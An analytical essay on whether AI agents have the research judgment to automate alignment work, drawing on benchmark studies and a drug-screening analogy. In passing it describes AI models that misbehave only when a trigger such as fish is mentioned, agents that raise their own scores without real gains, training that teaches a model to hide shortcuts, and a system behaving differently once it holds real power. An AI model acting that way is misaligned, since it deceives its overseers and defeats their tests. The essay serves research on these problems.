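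The seven models together found all eight missing results from a paper about training models on written descriptions of their intended values, but only two of seven from *Conditional Misalignment*. That paper trained models on a mixture of ordinary recipes and recipes with poisonous fish. The trained models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The five results the seven models missed concerned inoculation prompting, in which developers request bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it afterwards. No model connected this technique to the recipe experiment, and even after the researchers revealed one of the five results, models rarely found another.

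The connection the models missed may have shown the authors' good judgment, or it may have been just one of several reasonable next steps. The models had other sensible ideas, such as asking someone who hadn't seen the training data to find the trigger. Giving a model 64 attempts also tests whether it can think of an experiment more than whether it can choose one. With only four attempts, no model found more than about three results on any paper, on average.

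Commenters said that four papers is a very small sample. One also noticed that the post claimed Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised a paper that came out after the model did. The post's author accepted that the check for memorisation was poor, but both the author and the commenter thought memorisation probably hadn't affected the results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgment over a longer project. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when data differ from what a model is used to. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both.

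The agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to the authors' own, but the agents judged poorly once results came in. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, often after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no good method existed. It had about 110 hours left but never started over with a different approach.

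An AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft found many of the faults that the human authors later raised, and it never recommended acceptance. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents also cited a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

Two projects can't show how often agents fail like this. The graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the researchers running the study already doubted that AI would soon improve itself. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. Still, a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could check them. Their results suggest that choosing a good proposal wouldn't be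 enough, because an agent also has to know when to give up on it.

### Ranking, filtering and setting the agenda

A laboratory that used a model to rank proposals would usually be comparing several answers to one question, and TASTE's models did worst in that case. The laboratory could hide the question and show the proposals in more than one order, since reversing the order changed one model's stated confidence by an average of 25 points. Even so, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time beats a coin toss by only about a third as much as a researcher who is right 77 per cent of the time. For cheap experiments like Kanke's, which cost about $3 each for an agent working alone, running all five is probably better than ranking them.

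Models may be more useful for rejecting proposals with a specific fault. A model can check whether someone has already published the idea, or whether two reviewers understood the proposal differently. Those two kinds of mistake caused about a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE. Models' general verdicts on quality are less reliable. Kanke cites research by Ho and colleagues in which models were strongly biased towards approving research ideas. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected everything, but both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

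A model that filters proposals can also remove the unusual ones that a laboratory most needs. In rTaste, models judging other agents' experiments were less likely than random selection to choose a non-obvious one that went beyond the paper. The model should therefore have to identify the fault in each proposal it rejects, and people should read a random sample of the rejected proposals.

People have also had trouble picking good AI-written proposals. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals, picked their two favourites and entered them in the fellowship programme's selection without saying that a model had written them. Nobody noticed, but one came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

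None of these studies asked a model to set a research agenda, for example by deciding whether deception or sabotage deserved more of a laboratory's time. The nearest evidence isn't encouraging. About 5 per cent of the experiments in rTaste opened a new direction, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. An agent that ran a research programme this way might drop any direction whose first small test failed.

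TASTE doesn't show that the preferences researchers agreed on were right, however, which weakens the case for letting people set the research agenda. People may choose directions better than models do, but nobody has compared the results of the two sets of choices.

### Testing choices against results

A laboratory or funder could make that comparison by paying for every proposal, including the ones that everybody disliked. The experiment might work like this:

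1. Collect 100 alignment proposals from people and agents. They should cover different threats, not just different ways of fixing one, and have the same length and format.
2. Before any work starts, have experienced researchers and several models rank all 100 separately. Seal the rankings, along with a random one for comparison.
3. Give every project the same budget, and don't tell the teams how anyone ranked their proposal.
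4. One and two years later, have people who haven't seen the rankings score what each project achieved.
5. Compare the total score of each judge's top ten with that of a random ten.

Funding every proposal would prevent a ranking from becoming self-fulfilling, which was Khosrowi's concern about performativity. It would also reveal good projects that every judge had ranked low.

Scoring the projects would be the hardest part. Experimental success is a poor measure, because a judge could score well by choosing safe projects. In rTaste, the experiments that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol designed passed their thresholds about half as often as those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, mainly because the GPT models set stricter tests. Half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still gave informative evidence.

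For alignment, the organisers could choose better measures in advance. They could check whether a project's fix for deception still worked on the next generation of models, or whether a new failure that a project warned of appeared in a later model. They could test a monitoring method on misaligned models that another team had built in secret. Expert opinion could cover the rest, but the experts might miss the same things as the people who made the rankings. A project on a rare and catastrophic failure could also be very valuable without producing anything that these measures would detect within two years.

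Good proposals can fail because of bad execution. In rTaste, two models ran the experiments, and the auditors judged 18 per cent of one model's work unsound, compared with 3 per cent of the other's. Two teams should therefore each attempt at least some of the same projects, to show how much the score depends on who does the work.

The experiment has to be large to be informative. If a judge ranks 40 projects and no scores tie, guessing would usually put between roughly 39 and 61 per cent of the pairs in the right order, so a model that got 60 per cent right could not be distinguished from one that was guessing. With 100 projects the range narrows to about 43 to 57 per cent. At the $15,000 a month that the fellowship programme allows for computing, 100 four-month projects would cost $6 million before pay, which is expensive for a charity but affordable for a leading AI company.

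A smaller test could come first. Kanke suggests giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments, letting it revise the split after the first results, and giving human researchers the same task. Using alignment papers would make the results more relevant, though the test would cover only short experiments.

Anthropic could also use the 74 proposals from December 2025. The organisers ranked them at the time, so they could now fund a random sample of the rejected ones and compare the results with those of the chosen projects. Models trained before the first results appeared could rank the proposals too.

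## Whether alignment research needs more judgment than capabilities research

Several researchers think alignment research needs more judgment than capabilities research. If so, each improvement in agents' execution would speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, and safety teams would have less and less time to prepare for each new model. If both fields needed the same amount of judgment, agents that choose research badly would hold both back about equally.

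### Why alignment might need more

Bowkis and colleagues argue that fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research because its goals are harder to measure than those of capabilities research. A team that wants a model to write better code can train it, count how many programming tests it passes, change the training and try again, because the tests measure more or less what the team wants. An alignment team has only proxies for what it wants, so someone also has to judge what to conclude from each score.

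Chen and colleagues also expect a difference, even though their own agents made quick progress. They don't think alignment research will stall, but they worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain". Unlike Bowkis and colleagues, they are thinking of failures that take days to appear and so are slow to study. More computing power or a good short test could largely solve that problem, but neither would show how a powerful system behaves when it can do real damage, which is the signal Bowkis and colleagues are missing.

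Researchers' impressions point in the same direction but aren't very consistent. According to Africa, Ryan Greenblatt named a lack of taste about what to pursue as the main bottleneck in alignment, but also said that capable executors are a key shortage.

### Why the fields might be similar

The main reason to expect little difference is Cotton-Barratt's point that alignment experiments require much the same abilities as capabilities research. An agent that can find out which training method raises a coding score can probably do the same for an honesty score. For failures that already have public benchmarks, Chen and colleagues describe the bottleneck as the time people spend proposing a method, running it and checking the result.

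But Cotton-Barratt leaves benchmark design out of this comparison, so he and Bowkis et al. could agree about any particular task and still disagree about how much of alignment research consists of tasks that someone can score.

Capabilities research also needs judgment, above all when experiments are expensive. A laboratory can try many training methods on small models but can afford few large training runs, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. A LessWrong post, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, argues that researchers with taste learn more from less computing power because they pick the right experiments. It quotes the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, which claimed that progress would hit "sharply diminishing returns" without better choice of experiments, because hardware is limited and experiments take time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*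 (2026) likewise lists agents' lack of taste and scarce computing power for experiments as possible bottlenecks in AI development.

Interviews with AI researchers support this. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, spoke to 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce plenty of both. One PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart.

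These researchers were talking about AI research in general, and they described the gap between execution and judgment much as alignment researchers do. But Field and colleagues didn't ask them to compare the two fields. Only about one in seven of those invited agreed to take part, and the interviews predate this year's models.

The dispute combines three questions: how much of the work is judgment, how hard that judgment is to check, and how serious the consequences of a wrong choice are. Alignment research could need more judgment in one of these senses but not the others.

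### How much of the work is judgment

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the work in either field is judgment. Anthropic asserts that setting directions makes up a "single-digit fraction" of AI development as a whole. It points out that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Between such ideas, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

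People also review work, in addition to setting its direction. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. So people can slow down even ordinary engineering, where they already know what they want to build.

The share of work that requires judgment also varies within each field. A team fixing jailbreaks with public benchmarks might spend most of its time on execution, while a team trying to define deceptive alignment might spend almost none. Africa's team considers strategic judgment its core function, so its experience probably overstates the share for alignment as a whole. The experience of Chen and colleagues probably understates it, because they chose problems with benchmarks. In capabilities research, speeding up a training program takes much less judgment than deciding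 what should replace the Transformer.

A laboratory could make a rough comparison of the two fields with fairly little effort by having researchers in both record for a month how many hours they spend choosing problems, defining measures, interpreting results, building things and waiting for experiments. Anthropic already uses internal work records to estimate how much of its research Claude leads, and it could sort the same records by field and type of work.

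### How hard the judgment is to check

Agents seem to be much better at judgment when they can see a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results but wrote no code. The same separate agent ran the experiments every time, so a model couldn't do well just by being a better programmer. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single GPU.

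Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard and measured taste by how much compute a researcher needed to reach a given score. If the expert needed 40 GPU-hours and the model needed 20, the model had a multiplier of 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so recent models have improved most at reaching a good result quickly.

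This is a limited kind of judgment, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and designed them to be easy to score. The experts were also better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An alignment team that didn't measure this variation could mistake a lucky result for a real improvement in safety.

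Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the score on four of the tasks. The models knew that their work would be scored but not how. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts they were measured against could see the score.

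The result suggests that hiding the score cuts a model's advantage roughly in half, which fits the argument of Bowkis and colleagues. But Opus 5 without the score still did about four times as well as Opus 4.5 with it. Better models also seem to do better at unscored research, at least when there is a definite right answer.

Without the score, the models built their own tests. Opus 5 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and performance on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Alignment researchers have to do something similar when they choose a proxy. But Jaffe and Sherburn could use the real score to find out whose test was better, and nobody has such a score for the alignment of a future system.

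Capabilities researchers sometimes have this difficulty too. Jaffe and Sherburn note that problems at the frontier rarely come with a clean measure, so researchers usually have to build an imperfect one. Kanke's agents, which weren't working on alignment, ranked their own experiments no better than if they had chosen the first one they wrote down. In a reply to comments on their benchmark, Baig and colleagues distinguish how easily research can be checked from whether it is about safety or capabilities, because they think both fields contain judgments that are hard to check. They don't know how well skill at easily checked judgments carries over to these.

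Still, a capabilities team that picks the wrong training method usually finds out, perhaps a few months later, when the large model does worse than expected on tests. Anthropic has used this kind of hindsight to test Claude's judgment. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour while working with Claude on a problem such as a training run that kept crashing. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, five months later, won 64 per cent.

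Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. The test also relies on problems that somebody eventually solved, so an alignment version could include questions such as why a model failed an honesty test, but not whether that honesty test was the right one to run.

### How much a wrong choice costs

Most bad choices in alignment research are probably cheaper than bad choices in capabilities research. Training a new model on 10,000 GPUs for 60 days costs $36 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price that Jaffe and Sherburn use. If the method was a poor choice, the laboratory has lost that money and two months. When one of Chen and colleagues' agents chose a poor method for reducing flattery, it lost about half an hour on one GPU.

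A capabilities team's mistakes are usually expensive but recoverable, because the team can train another model. Mistakes in a few alignment judgments could do far more harm, because a laboratory may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous system.

Alignment and capabilities research are harder to separate here than they seem, because people who think of themselves as doing capabilities research may make some of the most consequential judgments about alignment. For example, a capabilities team might choose a training method that raises a model's coding score but also teaches it to hide its shortcuts. The team would conclude from the score that it had chosen well, and an alignment team would have to discover the problem.

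How long to spend on a decision also depends on how bad a mistake would be. A team that risks losing only half an hour of computing should probably just try the idea, while one deciding whether to release a system should take its time. Alignment research could therefore involve a larger share of judgment because its final decisions deserve more care, even if its everyday work is as easy to automate as that of any other research.

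### What the difference would do to speed

Suppose judgment takes half the time in an alignment project and a quarter of the time in a capabilities project, and that agents make execution ten times faster. By the earlier speed-up formula:

alignment: 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = about 1.8

capabilities: 1 / (0.25 + 0.75/10) = about 3.1

Capabilities research would then progress about 1.7 times as fast as alignment research, even though both had the same agents. Suppose building a new model used to take twelve months and the alignment work for it took ten, so the alignment work was done two months early. With these speed-ups, the model would take 3.9 months and the alignment work 5.5. The laboratory would have to hold the model back for more than six weeks or release it before the alignment work was done.

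Even faster agents would make this worse. If execution became 100 times faster, the speed-ups would be about 2.0 and 3.9, close to their limits of 2 and 4. The shares are assumptions, though, and the gap depends heavily on them:

| Judgment in alignment | Judgment in capabilities | Alignment speed-up | Capabilities speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 50 per cent | 40 per cent | 1.8 | 2.2 |
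| 30 per cent | 25 per cent | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 5.3 | 6.9 |

The formula also leaves out the time that researchers spend waiting for training runs, which agents can't shorten by writing code faster. Limits on computing power came up in 11 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews. If a capabilities project were a quarter judgment, a quarter waiting and half execution, agents that execute ten times faster would speed it up by a factor of only about 1.8, the same as for the alignment project. The gap would disappear, provided alignment researchers didn't have to wait as well.

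Better taste in agents could reopen it. A model with Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 needs less than half as much compute to reach the same score. If it cut the waiting time by the same factor, the capabilities speed-up would rise to about 2.4. This is a generous reading of *TasteVal*, whose tasks each used a single GPU, but it shows how better judgment could help agents on scored problems before they can choose problems well. Alignment projects with good benchmarks would benefit too, though there may be fewer of them.

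### What would narrow the gap

Better measures would help by turning some of the work that needs judgment into execution. If they reduced judgment's share of alignment work from 50 to 40 per cent, the speed-up would rise from 1.8 to 2.2, and at 25 per cent it would match the capabilities figure. Cotton-Barratt thinks the prospect of automated experiments makes it more valuable to work out now what they should measure. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for cheap, short tests that reliably predict the results of long, expensive ones, so that agents could get feedback within hours on failures that develop slowly.

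Designing a measure takes judgment too, but many projects can then use it. If a benchmark took two weeks to design and saved three days of judgment in each of ten projects, it would save about three times as much time as it took to design. A flaw in it would also affect all ten. Some of the judgment may also be hard to remove. Africa reports a view from Google DeepMind that evaluating alignment may be fundamentally harder than achieving it. He also cites Carlsmith's more hopeful view that people could check the case for a system's safety through several independent lines of evidence. If that works, alignment would depend less on a few people's strategic judgment.

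Having more people direct the research could help as much as better measures. If twice as many people could make the same decisions in half the time, the alignment speed-up would be about 3.3, slightly more than the capabilities figure. Decisions don't usually divide so neatly, because two people choosing one definition of deception have to talk to each other. It would be easier to give them separate projects. Each project would take as long, but the team would finish twice as many. This would work well for a list of unrelated failures and badly for the final safety assessment, which has to combine all the results. A laboratory could also move experienced people from capabilities to alignment research, which would slow capabilities research. Their judgment might not transfer, though.

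By this formula, more computing power would help least. If alignment teams used it to make execution 20 times faster instead of ten, their speed-up would rise only from 1.8 to 1.9. But other research might not lose much. Safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing in the sample week in July, so doubling its share would leave only about 6 per cent less for everything else.

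The extra computing power would be more useful for getting better evidence than for running more experiments of the same kind. Teams could repeat their experiments to learn which improvements were real, as the best human experts did in *TasteVal*, or run models for days to look for failures that shorter tests miss. They could also build several proxies and see which best predicted the next model's behaviour. That would make some alignment judgments easier to check, but only those about behaviour the next model showed.

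## Whether more experiments make up for poor choices: the precedent of drug screening

Extra computing power would let agents test more ideas, much as better tools did for the drug industry. Between 1950 and 2010, the tools for finding new drugs became far cheaper and faster, but the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold. Anyone who hopes to make up for agents' weak judgment with thousands of experiments needs a reason to expect alignment research to turn out differently.

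### Eroom's law

Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, which describes how quickly computer chips improve. The number of new drugs per billion dollars halved about every nine years, which amounts to a roughly 100-fold drop over sixty years.

Meanwhile, research tools were improving by similar or larger factors. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure came to take less than a thousandth of the labour it had fifty years earlier. Yet drug candidates were more likely to fail in clinical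 trials than in the 1970s.

One of the new tools was high-throughput screening, which tests huge collections of chemicals automatically. A company starts with a target, usually a protein that it thinks plays a part in a disease. Robots put a little of the protein into thousands of tiny wells on plastic plates and add a different compound to each well. A detector then measures a signal, such as a glow, that shows whether the compound has stuck to the protein or blocked its activity. Researchers call this kind of test an assay. Chemists modify the compounds with the strongest signals, and the few that still look promising go on to tests in cells and animals, then to clinical trials in patients.

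A compound that binds to a protein in a lab test may not help a patient. The clearest example in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, is antibiotics. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in living animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies screened around 10 million compounds against individual targets and had less success. Animal tests are slow, but a single test shows whether the compound works, whether the body absorbs it and whether it is poisonous.

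The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the early researchers may have found the easiest antibiotics. Scannell and Bosley object that this kind of explanation is often circular, since people tend to judge how easy a drug was to find by how soon somebody found it.

### A better test or more tests

Scannell and Bosley's explanation depends on predictive validity, which is how closely a test's ranking of candidates matches their ranking on the outcome that matters. For a drug, that outcome is whether it works in patients. Scannell and Bosley measure predictive validity with a correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 if the test's scores track the outcome perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it.

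A test with r = 0.3 would put two randomly chosen candidates in the right order about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 per cent for r = 0.4 and about 67 per cent for r = 0.5. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would regard a change of 0.1 in r as small, if they could detect it at all.

In Scannell and Bosley's model, every candidate drug has a test score and a true value, and both follow bell curves. A company advances only the candidates that score above a cut-off. The more candidates it can test, the higher it can set the cut-off, so a company that can test 1,000 candidates for each one it needs can set it so that only the top thousandth pass. An advanced candidate succeeds only if its true value also exceeds a threshold. Scannell and Bosley set this threshold so that either one in 100 or one in 100,000 of all candidates would exceed it, then calculated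 what share of the advanced candidates would succeed.

Over much of the range they examined, raising r by 0.1 increased that share more than testing ten times as many candidates did. In some cases, it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number of tests. Extra testing hardly helped when r was close to zero, but it helped a great deal when r was high and good candidates were very rare. They therefore advise companies to improve a test's predictive validity before trying to run it faster.

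### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows why r matters so much. Suppose agents score N research ideas and a laboratory adopts the one with the best score. Scores and true values both follow bell curves, and the unit is one standard deviation, so the average idea has a value of 0 and an idea with a value of 1 is better than about 84 per cent of the others. Then:

expected true value of the chosen idea = r × expected highest score among N ideas

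The chosen idea scores high partly because it is good and partly because of luck or flaws in the test. On average, only the fraction r of its lead is real. The expected highest score is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean for 100 ideas and 3.85 for 10,000.

| Ideas tested | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.27 |
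| 10,000 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.70 |

With r = 0.3, testing 10,000 ideas instead of 100 raises the expected value of the chosen idea from 0.75 to 1.16. With r = 0.5, testing only 100 ideas gives 1.25. To match that with r = 0.3, the agents would have to test about 40,000 ideas.

The first experiments still add a lot. If a researcher has time for five attempts, the expected value with r = 0.3 is about 0.35. With 150 attempts, roughly the number Anthropic's agents made on each alignment failure in August, it is about 0.79. Another 1,350 attempts would raise it only to about 1.01. Agents can therefore beat a few human attempts by searching more, even though a further tenfold increase adds little.

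The example treats value as a matter of degree, whereas in Scannell and Bosley's model a candidate either succeeds or fails. Suppose instead that only the best 1 per cent of ideas are any use. With r = 0.3, the best-scoring of 100 ideas has about a 5 per cent chance of being that good. Either testing 10,000 ideas or increasing r to 0.5 would raise the chance to about 11 per cent, and doing both would raise it to about 32 per cent. Scannell likewise told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that quality beats quantity but that the best combination is "quality plus quantity".

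If only one idea in 100,000 were good enough, testing more ideas would work better than using the better test, though both would probably fail. Testing 10,000 ideas with r = 0.3 would find a good one about 6 times in 10,000, against about 4 times in 10,000 for testing 100 ideas with the better test.

Either way of counting could suit alignment research. Measuring value by degree fits ordinary faults, because a method that halves a model's flattery is useful even if a better one exists. The rare-success model would fit better if only an exceptional idea could make a superhuman system safe.

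### From compounds to research ideas

Scannell and Bosley think their model applies wherever good candidates are rare and researchers use a series of measurements to narrow down many possibilities. They don't discuss alignment, so the comparison below extends their argument beyond their evidence.

| Drug research | Alignment research |
|---|---|
| Compound | Research idea, such as a new way to train against deception |
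| Assay | Alignment benchmark |
| Screening robots | Agents running experiments |
| Clinical trial | Behaviour of a more capable system in real use |

In this comparison, agents increase N, the number of ideas tested, but r depends mostly on whoever chooses the benchmark. If people choose a good benchmark, agents can make up for poor judgment about methods by testing more of them. But every extra experiment on a poor benchmark, whether people or agents chose it, relies on the same poor measure, so more experiments can make up for poor choices of method much more easily than for poor choices of what to measure.

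Research judgment also has a predictive validity. Scannell and colleagues count a scientist's gut feeling and a management committee's vote as decision tools, along with assays and animal tests, because people use all of them to decide which candidates to pursue. In these terms, a researcher with good taste has a high r before anyone runs an experiment.

Laboratories may also have to choose between a quick test and a more valid one. Suppose a quick test takes half an hour on one GPU and has r = 0.3, while a thorough test takes 50 hours and has r = 0.5. With 5,000 GPU-hours, agents could run the quick test on 10,000 ideas or the thorough one on 100. By the formula, the thorough test would do slightly better, and people would have 100 results to read instead of 10,000. Both correlations are invented, and if the difference between them were smaller, the quick test could do better.

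The agents could also use the quick test to choose ideas for the thorough one, much as drug companies test compounds on plates before testing them in animals. Scannell and Bosley compared series of tests in which each test kept the top tenth of candidates. A single test with r = 0.9 needed 14 candidates for every success. Two tests needed 33 when all the correlations were 0.7, and three needed 70 when they were all 0.6. The single test also produced a higher share of successes. Adding a second test can even reduce that share if its results resemble the first test's but have little relation to the outcome. Agreement with another benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark is valid.

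Tests are more useful together when they fail for different reasons. Scannell told Lubroth about a possible treatment for nerve damage that had worked in 12 placebo-controlled studies in macaques, rats, mice and pigs, with injuries that ranged from spinal damage to normal ageing. Each animal model was probably a poor guide to people, but for different reasons, so they were unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. He calls this "uncorrelated wrongness". Scannell co-founded a company to develop the treatment, so he isn't a neutral judge of this example, and the results don't yet show that it works in people. But the same reasoning would apply to combining a behavioural audit with an examination of a model's internals.

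### How valid alignment benchmarks might be

Neither Anthropic's April study nor its August study measured r for an alignment benchmark against a production model's behaviour. Their results suggest that r can be low, since a method that did well on one prompt-injection benchmark barely helped on another, and the April method gave no significant improvement on a production model. Two cases are too few to estimate r, and the first compares two benchmarks with each other, not a benchmark with a production model.

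Further search can also lower r. A compound doesn't change in response to its score, but agents study their scores and adjust the next method to raise them. He and colleagues saw this in their loops, where gains on the agent's own score outgrew gains on separate tests. The worked example assumes that r stays the same as agents try more ideas, so it probably exaggerates what further search would add. It also treats the ideas as independent, but agents often propose close variations on the same one. A thousand variations on a familiar method might count as only a few dozen independent ideas.

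Drug chemists had a similar problem when they improved compounds after screening. Scannell told Lubroth that chemists at first tried to make their compounds act more strongly on the target, and ended up with compounds that were very poor in other ways. By the time more realistic tests revealed the faults, the chemists couldn't fix them. James Black's team, which developed drugs to reduce stomach acid in the early 1970s, did some of its work in live animals. Each round was slow and covered few compounds, but it measured strength, side effects and how the body handled the drug at once. Optimising several benchmarks together serves the same purpose for the agents.

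A test can also be valid for one kind of problem and not for others. From 1955, the US National Cancer Institute routinely screened compounds on two fast-growing lines of mouse leukaemia cells. Scannell and colleagues point out that such screens found drugs that worked well in some rare, fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but did much less for most others. A test's "domain of validity" is their term for the range of cases in which it predicts well. An alignment benchmark made of short conversations may similarly predict how a model behaves in a chat but reveal little about an agent that works alone for a week. If so, running the benchmark many more times would teach agents little about the longer task.

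### Why the best tests disappear

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average test in use became less valid over time because good tests led to successful drugs and were then no longer needed. Models of stomach acid secretion predicted patients' responses well, and researchers used them to find safe and effective drugs. When the patents expired, cheap versions filled the market, and companies had less reason to look for new ones. Research moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where poor tests stayed in use because nobody had found a cure.

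Independent evidence fits part of this account. Shih and colleagues, whose work Scannell and colleagues cite, examined about 15,000 combinations of disease and mechanism of treatment. For some combinations, such as proton pump inhibitors (drugs that reduce stomach acid) for duodenal ulcers, every candidate succeeded, while for others every candidate failed. This shows that success rates differ widely between areas of research, but not that worse tests caused the differences. Scannell and Bosley present the decline in predictive validity as a hypothesis. It is hard to check because companies rarely know how well their tests predict results in people.

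The same could happen in alignment research, even though patents and cheap drugs play no part in it. Agents will make the fastest progress on failures that already have good benchmarks. As they fix those, more of the remaining work will be on failures that people can't measure well, such as a system that behaves differently once it has real power. The average r of the benchmarks still in use would then fall, even if no single benchmark got worse. A laboratory that judged its agents by their early results would expect too much from them later.

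People may also keep using a poor benchmark because it is convenient. Scannell and Bosley note that companies can easily count how many compounds they test and report the figure to managers, whereas a test's predictive validity is at best an educated guess. AI companies have similar measures, such as OpenAI's count of agent-workdays, which shows how much work agents do but not whether it is useful. Scannell also told Lubroth that people who work on a disease rarely admit their models are bad, because they worry that managers will cut their programmes. A safety team whose funding depends on progress on a benchmark could have the same worry.

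### Where the comparison is weak

The fall in drug productivity had other causes, most of which have no clear counterpart in alignment. In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues named four:

- Old drugs become cheap when their patents expire, so new ones have to compete with an ever-better collection of them.
- Regulators became more cautious, which made research more expensive.
- Companies with good profits solved problems by adding staff and money.
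- Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and large-scale screening would improve the odds of finding a drug that works.

Only the last of these is about testing more candidates. No regulator has to approve an alignment method before a lab uses it, and a good fix for flattery doesn't make a fix for deception less valuable. AI companies might well overspend on automated research, but that wouldn't make their benchmarks less valid.

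Given these other causes, the hundredfold fall in productivity might have been even larger without cheaper screening. The number of new drugs didn't fall. The OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay by Scannell, puts it at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while the cost of each drug rose. The precedent shows that an industry can improve its tools enormously without a matching rise in useful results, but not that more testing makes results worse.

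The decline has not continued. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010, and his OECD essay reports a modest improvement, with annual approvals roughly doubling. *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the US regulator's drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025. But the consultancy Deloitte estimates that the average cost of taking a late-stage drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. It puts the return on research spending at 7.0 per cent in 2025, and only 2.9 per cent without GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the new obesity treatments.

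Better tests may partly explain why the decline stopped. For some rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, researchers can now build models that closely resemble the patients' condition. Scannell and colleagues cite evidence that projects with human genetic support are about twice as likely to succeed as others. However, drugs for rare diseases treat fewer patients, so a rise in approvals overstates the benefit to health. Companies may also have picked the diseases that were easiest to model.

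Drug companies can deliberately choose diseases that offer better evidence. According to Drug Target Review, Vertex and Regeneron concentrate on diseases with unusually strong human genetic evidence, a strategy Scannell calls "problem choice". Alignment researchers can use this strategy only up to a point. A drug company can leave Alzheimer's disease to others and still sell a good treatment for something else, but an AI laboratory that fixes only the failures it can measure will release a system that still has the other failures.

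### Faster revision, but no trial

Alignment researchers have an advantage in speed. Drug developers may wait years or decades to learn whether a test predicted results in patients. If agents find a trick that raises a benchmark score without making the model safer, people can change the benchmark and rerun every method within days. Drug researchers can't retest every past compound on a new animal model nearly as quickly. New tests have sometimes transformed drug research too. Researchers couldn't practically develop drugs that act directly on the hepatitis C virus until they found a way to make its genetic material copy itself in laboratory cells.

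Revising a benchmark quickly mostly helps when people can see that it is wrong. They can see this when an agent writes nonsense that the scoring program accepts, but they may not when a model behaves well in every test and would behave differently in a situation that nobody has created. The drug industry discovers many such errors in clinical trials. Scannell estimates that around 90 per cent of projects that reach human trials fail, although they presumably did well in cells and animals. Trials expose some patients to harm, but they are supervised, and researchers can stop them.

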